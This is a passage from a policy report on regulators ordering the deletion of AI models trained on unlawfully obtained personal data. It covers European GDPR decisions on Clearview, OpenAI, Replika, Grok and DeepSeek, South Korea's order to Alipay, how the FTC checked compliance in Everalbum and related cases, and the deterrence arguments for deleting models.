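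The commissioner's argument starts with how a tokeniser splits text into tokens. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about a person. The model holds only numerical relationships between tokens, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü" in a given context, and these reflect patterns across all the training text. The commissioner contrasts tokens with what the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one.

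The commissioner then addresses the fact that researchers have extracted training data from language models. Under the Court's case law, information counts as personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner argues that extraction takes expertise and money, and that confirming an output is a real record requires the training data. Some attacks may also be crimes under German law. The Danish authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate conclusions.

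The argument about tokens would also imply that paper files contain no personal data, since individual letters aren't about anybody either. The relevant test is whether someone can read the record back out. Researchers extracted nearly the whole of the first Harry Potter book from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, even though its tokeniser had also split the text into fragments. The HmbBfDI is right that no key will restore the entire training set the way a key restores an encrypted file, but under data protection law it is enough that one person's record can be recovered.

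The argument about effort is stronger, though it depends on facts that change. The paper cites an extraction experiment whose queries cost only $200, but objects that this figure excludes the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text. A developer can make that comparison far more easily because it already has its own training data, and the EDPB considers the developer's means as well as a stranger's. The Board also points out that people may obtain personal data from a model by accident, without any laborious or illegal attack.

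Others in Germany disagree with Hamburg. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that all large language models memorise some of their training data, including personal data, so the GDPR continues to apply after training. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation on AI models on the premise that they can reproduce personal information verbatim. The EDPB's case-by-case test, adopted five months after the Hamburg paper, rules out the general claim that language models never hold personal data, but allows a developer to prove that a particular model doesn't.

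### The orders against Clearview AI

The main measures that European authorities have actually taken are below, with a South Korean order for comparison.

| Company and authority | Measure | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI: Italy, 2022 | €20 million fine; ban on further collection; erase data on people in Italy | Data and processing |
| Clearview AI: UK, 2022 | £7.5 million fine; stop collecting and delete UK residents' data | Data and processing |
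| Clearview AI: Greece, 2022 | €20 million fine; ban; delete data on people in Greece | Data and processing |
| Clearview AI: France, 2022 | €20 million fine; stop, and delete data on people in France within two months | Data and processing |
| Clearview AI: Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million fine; end the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Processing |
| Luka (Replika): Italy, 2023 and 2025 | Temporary limit; later a €5 million fine and an order to comply | Processing |
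| OpenAI (ChatGPT): Italy, 2023 and 2024 | Temporary limit; nine required measures; later a €15 million fine, since annulled | Processing, and data on request |
| X (Grok): Ireland, 2024 | Court proceedings, ended by X's undertaking to stop using certain posts | Processing |
| DeepSeek: Italy, 2025 | Limit on processing Italian users' data | Processing |
| Alipay: South Korea, 2025 | Destroy a credit-related scoring model | Model |

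Clearview, an American company, has collected billions of photos of faces from websites and social media. Its software computes an embedding for each face, and a police officer who uploads a picture gets back the closest matches. Each deletion order covers the photos and embeddings of people in one country, but not the neural network that computes the embeddings. Clearview could still use that network on new photos, so the ban on further collection matters as much as the deletion.

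Complying would also have been difficult. Clearview's chief executive said in 2022 that the company could not tell from a public photo whether someone lived in France. For example, someone who lives in Lyon may appear only in a photo that a friend posted from New York. Deleting the data of everyone in France might require first identifying everyone in the database, or deleting the data of many people who live elsewhere.

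Clearview did not obey the orders. It has disputed that European regulators have authority over it, and it has no EU office they could search or assets there they could easily seize. The French authority warned the company in 2021 and got no reply. After fining Clearview, it received no proof of compliance, so in 2023 it demanded a further €5.2 million for the delay. When the Dutch authority announced a fine in 2024, it said the earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct and that it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, saying Clearview had ignored the European fines and bans.

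A British tribunal overturned Clearview's fine and deletion notice in October 2023. It held that the law did not cover the activities of Clearview's customers, which were foreign law enforcement and security bodies. Two years later the Upper Tribunal found that the regulator did have jurisdiction, and it sent the case back.

A regulator that can't make a company delete photos is unlikely to have more success with a model. The Clearview cases are weak evidence about model deletion, since none of the five authorities tried it, but they show that enforcement is an obstacle in Europe, as well as the lack of a suitable power.

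### Italy's decisions on chatbots

The Italian authority, the Garante, has moved faster against chatbots than its counterparts. In February 2023 it temporarily stopped Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, from processing Italian users' data, largely because of risks to children. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to bring its processing into compliance. The Garante left the training of the underlying model to a separate inquiry.

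On 30 March 2023 the Garante used point (f) against ChatGPT, limiting OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. Twelve days later, in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante offered to lift the limit if OpenAI took nine measures under point (d). OpenAI had to explain its training to people whose data it had collected, including those who had never used ChatGPT. It had to let them object to the use of their data and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to add an age check and run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the measures required OpenAI to retrain or delete models it had already trained.

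One of them came fairly close to addressing unlearning by requiring OpenAI to give people a tool for correcting false statements that ChatGPT made about them or, where the state of the technology made correction impossible, for having their data erased. The order did not specify whether this meant erasure from the model. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), OpenAI later told the authority that it handled correction requests by training the model further where possible, and otherwise by filtering the outputs so that ChatGPT would not return the information. A filter doesn't change the weights, so they still contain whatever the model had retained about the person.

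That second decision ended the investigation with a €15 million fine, about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. The Garante found that OpenAI could not show it had identified a legal basis for training its models before training began. The entire Italian population was potentially affected, since anyone might appear on a public web page that OpenAI had collected. The Garante also found that the infringements had given OpenAI a competitive advantage and therefore financial benefits.

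Rohit Chopra had used much the same reasoning to justify destroying Everalbum's models, but the Italian authority treated the benefit as a reason for a larger fine. It fined OpenAI €9 million for failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, €320,000 for failing to notify it of a data breach, and €5.68 million for not properly carrying out the information campaign. It then ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI could keep using its models. The decision came six weeks before the EDPB's opinion, so the authority did not yet have the Board's explicit statement that it could order a model erased, though Article 58(2) did not change in between.

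On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision, including the fine, because the wrong country's regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, three weeks after Italy opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its establishment. The Italian authority kept the infringements it considered finished and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court rejected this split and held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland, because the Italian authority had not yet made a final decision when the Irish authority took the lead.

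The court did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled fine the only final GDPR decision covering the period when generative AI first reached the public. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

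*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, questions whether Ireland can take over the finished infringements, because they happened before OpenAI had an establishment there. If Ireland cannot, the ruling leaves no authority competent to deal with them. The objection is serious for model deletion because training is often complete before a foreign developer opens a European office. A developer could train a model on Europeans' data, face investigations in several countries, and then end them all by setting up a subsidiary. The commentary suggests that the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

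The judgment also gives some idea of how a court might treat the EDPB's view on deleting models. The Tribunale di Roma relied heavily on an earlier EDPB opinion about changes of lead authority. It described the opinion as soft law, meaning authoritative guidance for courts and regulators that is not binding like a regulation, and then annulled a decision that departed from it. A regulator that ordered a model erased could cite Opinion 28/2024 in the same way, as could a company told to erase an anonymous model.

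DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has no EU establishment, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. The Italian authority announced on 30 January 2025 that it was blocking the company (Chiara, 2025, *European Data Protection Law Review*). The authority limited the processing of Italian users' data after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026 and has kept an official service out of Italy. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so people in Italy and elsewhere still run them on their own computers, and an order to delete DeepSeek's own copy would have changed very little.

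### Ireland, X and Grok

Ireland's regulator is the lead authority for many large American technology firms, and it has preferred to persuade them to change their plans. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public posts. Meta began training in May 2025 after adding safeguards such as clearer notices, an improved way to object, and steps to remove identifying details from the data. Pausing before training avoids a dispute over what to do with a trained model.

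X was already using the public posts of its European users to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI, when the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order in August 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, which it had been processing since May. The case ended in September, when X made the suspension permanent.

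The settlement stopped X from using those posts, but it is not known to have required the destruction of any version of Grok. If xAI had already trained a model on the posts, that model would have kept their influence, just as Amazon kept the Alexa models it had trained on children's recordings. The settlement also did not decide whether the training had been lawful. The Irish authority opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

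No European authority is publicly known to have compelled a company to destroy a trained model. The EDPB says authorities could do so, but this is still untested, and any authority that tries will have to defend the order's proportionality and perhaps prove that the weights contain personal data. Cross-Border Data Forum argues that informal pressure has achieved a good deal without formal sanctions, since OpenAI introduced an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks of the Italian ban. The argument holds for how companies collect and use data after such pressure, but these changes don't help people whose data is already in a model.

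### South Korea's order to Alipay

The clearest order of this kind outside the United States comes from South Korea. In January 2025, the country's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025) ordered Alipay's Singapore company to destroy a model that calculated "NSF" (non-sufficient funds) scores. These scores estimated whether a customer would have enough money to cover purchases in Apple's App Store.

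Apple had engaged Alipay to process payments and calculate the scores. To build the model, the Korean payment service Kakao Pay sent Alipay information about all its users three times between April and July 2018. The data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of recent payments and transfers. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in total, and Alipay used it to produce scores and update the model. Kakao Pay had not obtained proper consent. Fewer than a fifth of its users had registered Kakao Pay as a payment method with Apple, and the data also covered Android users, who did not need Apple's shop.

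The PIPC fined Kakao Pay about 5.97 billion won ($4.2 million) and Apple about 2.4 billion won. It announced no fine for Alipay, but ordered the company to destroy the model because Alipay had built it on data it received unlawfully. The PIPC said this would address the root cause of the violations. Like the FTC, it looked at where the model came from and did not consider whether anyone could recover a customer's balance from the weights.

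The Korean commission's order also applied to Alipay, which built the model and had received the data from Kakao Pay, whereas the FTC's Avast order did not bind the buyers of browsing data. The commission dealt with both companies in one set of decisions. It announced no deadline for the destruction and did not explain how it would check that a company in Singapore had complied.

IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* treats the case as the moment when model deletion became a reality in Korea. The case was unusually easy, though, because the model had one narrow purpose and the commission found that it relied on data Alipay should never have received. Deleting it therefore meant losing little lawful work. It would be much harder to justify deleting a general-purpose language model that contained the same customers' records among trillions of other words.

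Kakao Pay challenged its own sanctions and lost at the Seoul Administrative Court in June 2026, Edaily reported. The court agreed with the commission that Alipay was working for Apple, not Kakao Pay, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*, which added that Kakao Pay was reportedly considering an appeal. The ruling supports the finding that the data was transferred unlawfully, but the suit did not cover the order to destroy Alipay's model.

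### Recall under the AI Act, and a proposed change to the GDPR

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate machinery or toys. National market surveillance authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to retrieve a system from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. The European Commission can similarly ask providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

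Recall differs from model deletion because a company can keep the weights, fix the fault and release the model again. The grounds also differ, since these powers address a product's risks or breaches of the AI Act, while training on unlawfully obtained personal data is primarily a matter for the GDPR. The two laws overlap in places. Makers of high-risk systems that process personal data must declare compliance with EU data protection law, though the EDPB warns that this declaration may not be conclusive. The AI Act also bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet, which fairly describes Clearview's business.

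In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, subject to safeguards and the usual weighing of other people's rights. The amendment would take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states both adopted it. Authorities would keep their powers under Article 58(2) but would have fewer occasions to use them against a model, because more training would be lawful.

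The same proposal covers sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that a developer collects unintentionally. A developer that found such data in its training set or model would have to remove it, unless removal took disproportionate effort. In that case, the developer would have to prevent the model from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it to others. OpenAI's filter for false statements about Italians works much the same way.

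## How compliance with deletion orders has been checked

The FTC set out a procedure for checking Everalbum's compliance, which South Korea's commission did not do in the Alipay case. The procedure consists almost entirely of documents that the company writes about itself. One of them, a report filed a year after the order, is public.

### What Everalbum had to file

The FTC issued the final order on 7 May 2021. It gave the company a series of deadlines.

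| When | What Everalbum had to do |
|---|---|
| Within 10 days | Swear that it had received the order, and give copies to directors and relevant managers |
| Within 30 days | Delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and swear that it had done so |
| Within 90 days | Delete the face embeddings of users who had not consented, and all the affected models, and swear that it had done so |
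| After one year | File a sworn report on its compliance with each part of the order |
| Within 14 days of the event | Report any merger, sale, bankruptcy filing or change of contact details |
| For 10 years | Give the order to each new manager it covers, and create compliance records, keeping each for five years |
| Within 10 days of a written request | Send the FTC further sworn reports or information, and produce records for copying |
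| For 20 years | Obey the order, with a fresh 20 years if the government sues over a violation |

A sworn statement must include the name, title and signature of the person making it, so someone at the company takes personal responsibility. Knowingly lying in one is a crime. A chief executive who mistakenly believes that every copy is gone does not commit perjury, but the company would still be in breach because the order requires deletion, not just a reasonable attempt.

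In its statement about the models, Everalbum had to confirm that it had destroyed them, but it did not have to list them, give dates, or explain how it had looked for copies. It had to give details only about material it kept because a law or government agency required it to. In the more detailed one-year report, the company had to "describe in detail whether and how" it was complying and discuss all the changes it had made to comply.

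An investigator could start with the company's records, which must include the names, job titles and dates of service of everyone whose work relates to the order. These would help the FTC find an engineer who had since left. The company must also keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance", but it only has to keep each record for five years. The deadline for destroying the models was in early August 2021, so Everalbum could lawfully have discarded its records of the deletion by August 2026, almost fifteen years before the order expires.

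FTC staff may interview anyone affiliated with the company who agrees to it, and that person may bring a lawyer. Staff may also pose as customers or suppliers. If people refuse to talk, the agency can still compel documents and testimony under the FTC Act, because the order expressly preserves those powers. But the FTC must first decide to investigate, and the order does not require it to.

The order does not provide for an inspection of Everalbum's servers, an independent assessor to confirm the deletion, or a technical test of the models that the company went on selling. The lack of an assessor is surprising, because the FTC's data security orders commonly require a company to hire an outside specialist to examine its security programme and report on it, typically every two years. Checking a deletion would arguably be a smaller job, since an assessor could have gone through Everalbum's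 storage, backups and training logs just once, in the summer of 2021.

The FTC had asked for more access in its order against Cambridge Analytica. The firm had to make its computer equipment and stored files available for copying, along with any passwords. The clause covers material about the firm's "role and assets", so the drafters may have been more interested in what the firm had done and owned than in confirming a deletion. Cambridge Analytica was also bankrupt and had never answered the complaint. Everalbum, which was still trading and had lawyers to negotiate for it, accepted no equivalent clause.

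When Marketplace asked the reporter Kate Kaye in 2022 how the FTC enforces these orders, she answered, "We don't really know." She could point only to the compliance reports, and wondered how the agency would learn anything beyond what a company chose to include. Everalbum filed its compliance report about six weeks later.

### Paravision's report

Everalbum had by then renamed itself Paravision. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, signed the report under penalty of perjury on 5 May 2022. The report reprints each clause of the order with the company's answer below it. Paravision answered the deletion clause in one sentence, stating that it had "timely submitted written statements to the Commission confirming it deleted the data required" under the clause's three parts.

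The third of those parts concerns models, so "data" is probably loose drafting. More importantly, the sentence refers to other documents, which the company did not attach. The report omits how many models Paravision destroyed, when it destroyed them, and what it did about checkpoints, backups and copies on customers' machines. This does not seem to meet the requirement to describe compliance in detail. The FTC could have demanded more within ten days, but it is unclear whether it did.

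Paravision attached more than thirty signed slips in which individuals, their names blacked out, acknowledged receiving the order. The slips don't prove that the models were destroyed. They may still have some practical value, because each signer had a copy of the order to destroy the models and could have told the FTC if one survived.

The report gives more detail about the products Paravision was selling in 2022. According to the company, none of that technology was trained on information collected through the Ever app; the training images came from public datasets, employees who had consented in writing, and suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts required them to obtain consent.

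Paravision swore to this claim and could be punished if it were false. The claim bears on the order's main purpose, which was to stop the company from profiting from its users' faces. But it covers only what the company was selling at the time, and a customer might still have been running an older version. Paravision's answers also leave open whether the new model was derived from an old one, because engineers can fine-tune or distill a model without reusing its original training photos. There is no sign that Paravision did either. The FTC could have found out what the company was willing to swear to on this point by asking one written question about where the new model's starting weights came from.

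Paravision had less reason to cheat than most companies in its position, because it had already replaced the technology. Paravision's *Why We Are Closing the Ever Photo Storage Service* explains that the consumer business had become unprofitable, and that the company told customers on 31 July 2020 that the service would close. The company promised to delete all the Ever photos and videos and to train no more models on them, but it did not promise to delete the models it had already trained. In September 2020 it released a new face recognition model. A spokesperson later said that this model used no data from Ever users and that the FTC's order "mirrors the course we had already set", according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*.

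The FTC announced the proposed settlement only in January 2021. When it made the order final that May, the company said it had already deleted the training data and the algorithms, as Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reported. So in the best-documented case of compliance, the company probably lost little by obeying. A firm whose only product was the model it had to destroy would have a much stronger incentive to keep a copy, but the same procedure would require no more proof.

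The public can read the report only because the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, asked for it. The group had been requesting the publication of such reports for years, according to its *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021). In February 2021, during the comment period on the Everalbum settlement, it asked the FTC to publish this one without waiting for a Freedom of Information Act request. The FTC agreed on 6 May, citing "substantial public interest" in the deletion requirement, but reserved the right to black out trade secrets and other confidential business information.

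That promise covered the compliance report but did not mention the sworn statements, the documents that confirm the deletion. It also applied only to Everalbum. Where the FTC has made no such promise, someone who wants to know how a company responded to its deletion clause may have to file a request and wait for the agency to decide what it can release.

### What investigators found after Cambridge Analytica's assurances

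Facebook relied on written assurances before the FTC did, and those assurances were about the data that later led to the first model deletion order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2019) described the sequence of events in a complaint accusing Facebook of misleading its investors.

On 11 December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using personality profiles made from Facebook users' data. The same day, a Facebook employee contacted the firm and Aleksandr Kogan, who had developed the app that collected the data. Within days, both confirmed that Kogan had given the firm personality scores he had calculated from the data. The employee told both to delete the scores and told Kogan to also delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica then told Facebook it had deleted what it had received.

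In June 2016 Kogan signed a certification that contradicted this account. He admitted that, besides the scores, he had given Cambridge Analytica the names, birthdays, locations and some of the page likes of about 30 million people. He also certified that he had deleted all the data from his app. The firm did not provide its own certification until April 2017, sixteen months after Facebook's first demand. It also admitted receiving the underlying data and stated that the data was gone.

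For the first six months, Facebook had an assurance of deletion from a firm that had not disclosed what it held. Anyone who accepts a statement that "the data" no longer exists also has to trust the other party's account of what the data was. Likewise, a company can truthfully swear that it destroyed every model on its list, but if the list is incomplete, no one can tell that from the statement.

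Facebook also had an obvious reason to ask whether Cambridge Analytica had kept the scores. Between August and November 2016, some members of Facebook's political advertising team knew that the firm was naming its advertising audiences after personality traits. This did not prove that the firm had kept the scores, because it might have worked out the traits from other sources.

Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica in March 2018. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, Grewal (2018), Facebook's deputy general counsel, wrote that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and a third recipient, Christopher Wylie, had all certified that they had destroyed the data. Facebook had just received reports that "not all data was deleted" and was trying to find out whether the reports were true.

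Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, went much further than reading certificates. It obtained search warrants and later described the results in a letter to a parliamentary committee (ICO, 2020). Its investigators reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. They also interviewed witnesses, although several senior figures refused to take part, and tried to reverse engineer how the firm had processed personal information.

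The ICO found data that appeared to have come from Kogan's company and Cambridge Analytica on servers, in personal Gmail accounts and elsewhere. It also found evidence that people had shared the data with staff at the University of Cambridge and the University of Toronto, among others. Cambridge Analytica had been planning to move its data offshore, out of the regulator's reach, but went out of business first.

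Even with this access, the investigators could not establish everything. Some of the devices they had seized were damaged or encrypted, and they could not always tell whether a dataset had come from Kogan's app. An inspection of Everalbum's systems might have had similar problems, but it would still have been a check by someone other than Everalbum.

The ICO did oversee the destruction of some models. When it began returning the seized material to the administrators of Cambridge Analytica's parent group, SCL, its staff made sure, where necessary, that "any data, models and derivatives are safely destroyed". This is much stronger proof than a company's statement, because the regulator held the equipment, but it covered only that equipment. The ICO required the other people and organisations it had contacted to provide certificates of deletion, the same kind of document that Facebook had accepted.

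The episode is not entirely fair evidence against the FTC's procedure, because Cambridge Analytica and Kogan gave their assurances to a private company, which could throw them off its platform or sue them. A false sworn statement to the FTC can lead to prosecution, which should make people more careful about what they sign. Stray copies are the more general problem, because someone who signs in good faith may not know that a colleague once emailed a dataset to a personal account. A file of model weights can also be copied to a personal account, and a small model may even fit in an email.

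### Clarifai's deletion without an order

In the OkCupid case, Clarifai, the company that held the photos, was not under any order. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Clarifai's chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for large sets of users' photos. The founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with demographic and location information, without a contract or any limits on how Clarifai could use them.

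According to the complaint, OkCupid and its parent then denied it for years. When *The New York Times* was preparing a story about the photos, executives drafted a statement that obscured what had happened. OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false. The FTC also alleged that the companies had tried to obstruct its investigation.

The settlement of 30 March 2026 binds Humor Rainbow, which owns OkCupid, and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. As filed, the FTC order forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal information. It has no deletion clause and does not mention Clarifai, which was not a party to the case.

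The FTC's powers to monitor the two companies are in some ways stronger than those it had over Everalbum. The companies must produce documents and appear for depositions within fourteen days of a written request. The FTC can also use the federal courts' discovery rules without first asking a judge, and one of those rules lets an investigator inspect and test a company's electronic records. This power would be very useful for checking whether a model is gone, but in this case there was no deletion to check. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order also lacks the continuing compliance programme that many earlier FTC privacy orders included.

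Clarifai nonetheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, according to a document seen by Reuters (*AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*). On 16 April the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. Reuters did not describe the certification to the FTC as covering the models.

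Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long they had been in use. It had held the photos for more than eleven years, and it sells facial recognition to other organisations. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but it could still have supplied others with a model trained on that data. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) concludes that nobody outside the company knows whether the models survive through licensing or in derived models.

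Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" and said the FTC should not have settled for less in the first place. Because Clarifai never accepted a deletion clause, the FTC could not seek penalties for breaching one if a copy of one of these models turned up. The government would have to show that the company had lied to it, or bring a new case over the original conduct. On paper, though, the outcome is close to that of Everalbum's order, which produced a written statement from the company that the models were gone.

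### Penalties for keeping a model

A company that keeps a model despite a deletion order can risk large penalties. Biometric Update reported a maximum penalty of $43,280 per violation in the Everalbum case, and the FTC Act treats each day of a continuing failure to obey an order as a separate offence. A company that secretly kept one model for a year could therefore face a penalty of up to $15.8 million. Everalbum paid nothing when it settled, so being caught with a copy could have cost it far more than the original case.

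The FTC has charged companies with violating its orders. In 2019, as the FTC noted in its Cambridge Analytica opinion, it settled charges that Facebook had violated a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. Facebook paid $5 billion. The FTC also charged Rite Aid, in its facial recognition case, with violating an earlier order.

Both of those charges concerned how a large business treated its customers over a long period. Such conduct tends to leave evidence outside the company, but a company could keep a model's weights in a private folder without leaving any. It is unclear whether the FTC has ever charged anyone with breaching a model deletion clause. Even if it never has, that would be weak evidence of compliance, because there would also be no charges if companies had kept their models and nobody had checked.

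In the two cases where outsiders discovered misuse of the data, journalists found it first. Facebook began asking questions because of reporting in *The Guardian*, and the FTC opened its OkCupid investigation after the *New York Times* article in 2019. That investigation took almost seven years to reach a settlement. If a reporter learned today that Paravision had kept one of its old models, the FTC could still bring a case, since the order runs until 2041. But the company no longer has to keep the records it made when it swore that it had deleted the models.

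## The case for deleting the whole model

Even an order that is hard to police may be worth making if the alternative lets a company profit from breaking the law. In *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), Slaughter, Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal argue that companies that collect data illegally should not profit "from either the data or any algorithm developed using it". In *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2022), the privacy lawyers Hutson and Winters quote a speech in which Slaughter compared model deletion with ordinary disgorgement. When a seller deceives its customers, the FTC routinely makes it give up the money they paid. The Ever app was free, so Everalbum had no payments to return. It had instead gained a better face recognition model from its users, so it had to give up that model.

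In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra In the Matter of Everalbum and Paravision*, Chopra (2021) argued that Google and YouTube still profited from illegally obtained children's data after settling with the FTC in 2019. The companies agreed to pay $170 million, according to the AI Incident Database, but kept their algorithms.

A month before the Everalbum settlement, *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2020) made a similar point about a private lawsuit. Facebook had agreed to pay $550 million to Illinois users who had accused it of improperly analysing their photos to develop face recognition. Each user would probably receive hundreds of dollars, but Facebook could use the algorithm worldwide and kept many of its benefits.

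Deletion doesn't recover the whole gain either, because a company may have sold a model for years before a regulator acts, and it keeps that revenue. In his speech, Chopra proposed releasing the wrongdoer's customers from their licences and contracts, which would at least cut off future income from the model, but the Everalbum order has no such term.

### Deterrence in numbers

Chopra argued that face recognition firms are racing to collect photos because more photos make a better algorithm. Telling a firm to get consent from now on is hardly a penalty, since the law already required that, and a small fine does little. He called deletion "one of the few sanctions that might actually deter" unlawful collection. The FTC could not fine Everalbum. Chopra blamed the commissioners, who had settled scores of similar cases without turning the principle behind them into a formal rule. Such a rule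 would have allowed penalties for a first offence.

Suppose a company can build a model worth 100, and a licence for the data costs 10. The company could instead take the data without permission, with a 50 per cent chance that a regulator will catch it and fine it 5. Computing and other costs are the same either way, so the example leaves them out. With a licence, the company ends up with 90. If it takes the data, it can expect on average:

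fine only: 100 − 0.5 × 5 = 97.5

fine and deletion: 100 − 0.5 × (5 + 100) = 47.5

With only a fine, taking the data is worth 7.5 more than buying the licence. Better detection would not change this, because even a company certain to be caught would rather pay the fine of 5 than pay 10 for the licence. If the regulator also deletes the model, buying the licence is worth almost twice as much as taking the data, and it remains the better choice as long as the chance of being caught is above about 9.5 per cent (10 divided by 105).

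These figures assume that deletion costs the company the model's full value. It doesn't have to cost that much to deter. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, being caught must cost more than 20 to outweigh the price of the licence, and the fine accounts for 5 of that. Deletion must therefore cost the company more than 15, and it could fall short in several ways:

- **The company can rebuild cheaply.** If it buys the licence after being caught, for 10, and repeats the training for 4, it loses only 14.
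- **The order comes late.** If the model has already earned 90 of the 100 it will ever earn, deletion takes only 10.
- **The company keeps a secret copy.** If it expects to get away with this nine times out of ten, deletion costs it 10 on average, plus whatever it risks by lying to the regulator.

The example also assumes that the company weighs the odds before breaking the law. Hutson and Winters point out that a mistake as simple as an out-of-date privacy policy could taint a model. The threat of deletion can't deter a company from a mistake it doesn't know it is making, though it may lead the company to check its policies more carefully.

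### Avoiding the need to set a price

A fine of more than 20 would also deter the company in the example, but the regulator would have to know the price of the licence and the chance of detection to set it. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion can be grossly disproportionate but still counts avoiding such calculations among its advantages. It is hard to put a dollar value on a loss of privacy, or to tell how large a fine would change the behaviour of a big company whose misconduct is part of a profitable business.

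Deleting the whole model avoids the need to estimate the company's gain by treating the model as the gain. This was only roughly true of Everalbum, which had also trained on faces from public datasets, and people who favour narrower remedies argue that deletion can destroy far more than a company gained. But a fine based on a poor estimate may also be far too high or too low, and it lets the company keep the model. Wilf-Townsend notes that the company will probably go on using the model if doing so brings no further penalty.

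### What a model can still reveal

The law professor Tiffany Li calls the lasting influence of deleted training data an "algorithmic shadow", a phrase that Wilf-Townsend adopts. Part of the concern is that a model can disclose this data. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 different training examples word for word from ChatGPT, and language models have revealed names and addresses this way. Compensating people for one leak doesn't prevent the next, but deleting the model does, provided no copies survive.

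This is a good reason to delete a model that has memorised private records, but the FTC's orders also cover models that have memorised none.

Wilf-Townsend also describes how a model trained on personal data can harm people without memorising their data, by inferring their health, religion or sexual orientation even if they were never in the training set. Deleting the model stops its inferences, but another model trained on lawfully obtained data could make the same ones. This harm therefore seems a better argument for restricting how companies use such models, as the FTC did with Rite Aid, than for deleting those trained on unlawfully obtained data.

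Li would go further than the FTC and make model deletion a right in privacy law. She accepts that this could increase the burden on companies, but argues that the greater risk would make them more careful with data. Bogen and colleagues regard it as an open question in Europe whether a right to erasure extends to models. Li's proposal would settle that question in favour of deletion.

### A rule that covers any use of the data

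One advantage of the phrase "in whole or in part" is that a regulator has to show only that the data went into a model, not how much the data improved it. Even a model's developers usually can't tell what it learned from a particular record, so a regulator that had to prove this might rarely succeed. In the published version of their article, as quoted by Wilf-Townsend, Hutson and Winters say that model deletion "levels the playing field for law enforcement". In the 2022 draft, they explain that companies know much more about their models than the agencies investigating them do.

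The rule also gives companies a reason to keep good records. If a company knows which data went into each model, it can delete the affected models and keep the rest. Without such records, it must also delete every model that might be affected before its chief executive can safely swear that no affected models remain. Hutson and Winters insist that poor records must not become an excuse.

Hutson and Winters admit that the remedy is blunt and could shut some companies down. They argue that it has to hurt, because companies otherwise have every incentive to collect as much data as they can. In the published version, they still argue that businesses causing "algorithmic harm" should lose significant portions of their AI work, including both datasets and models.

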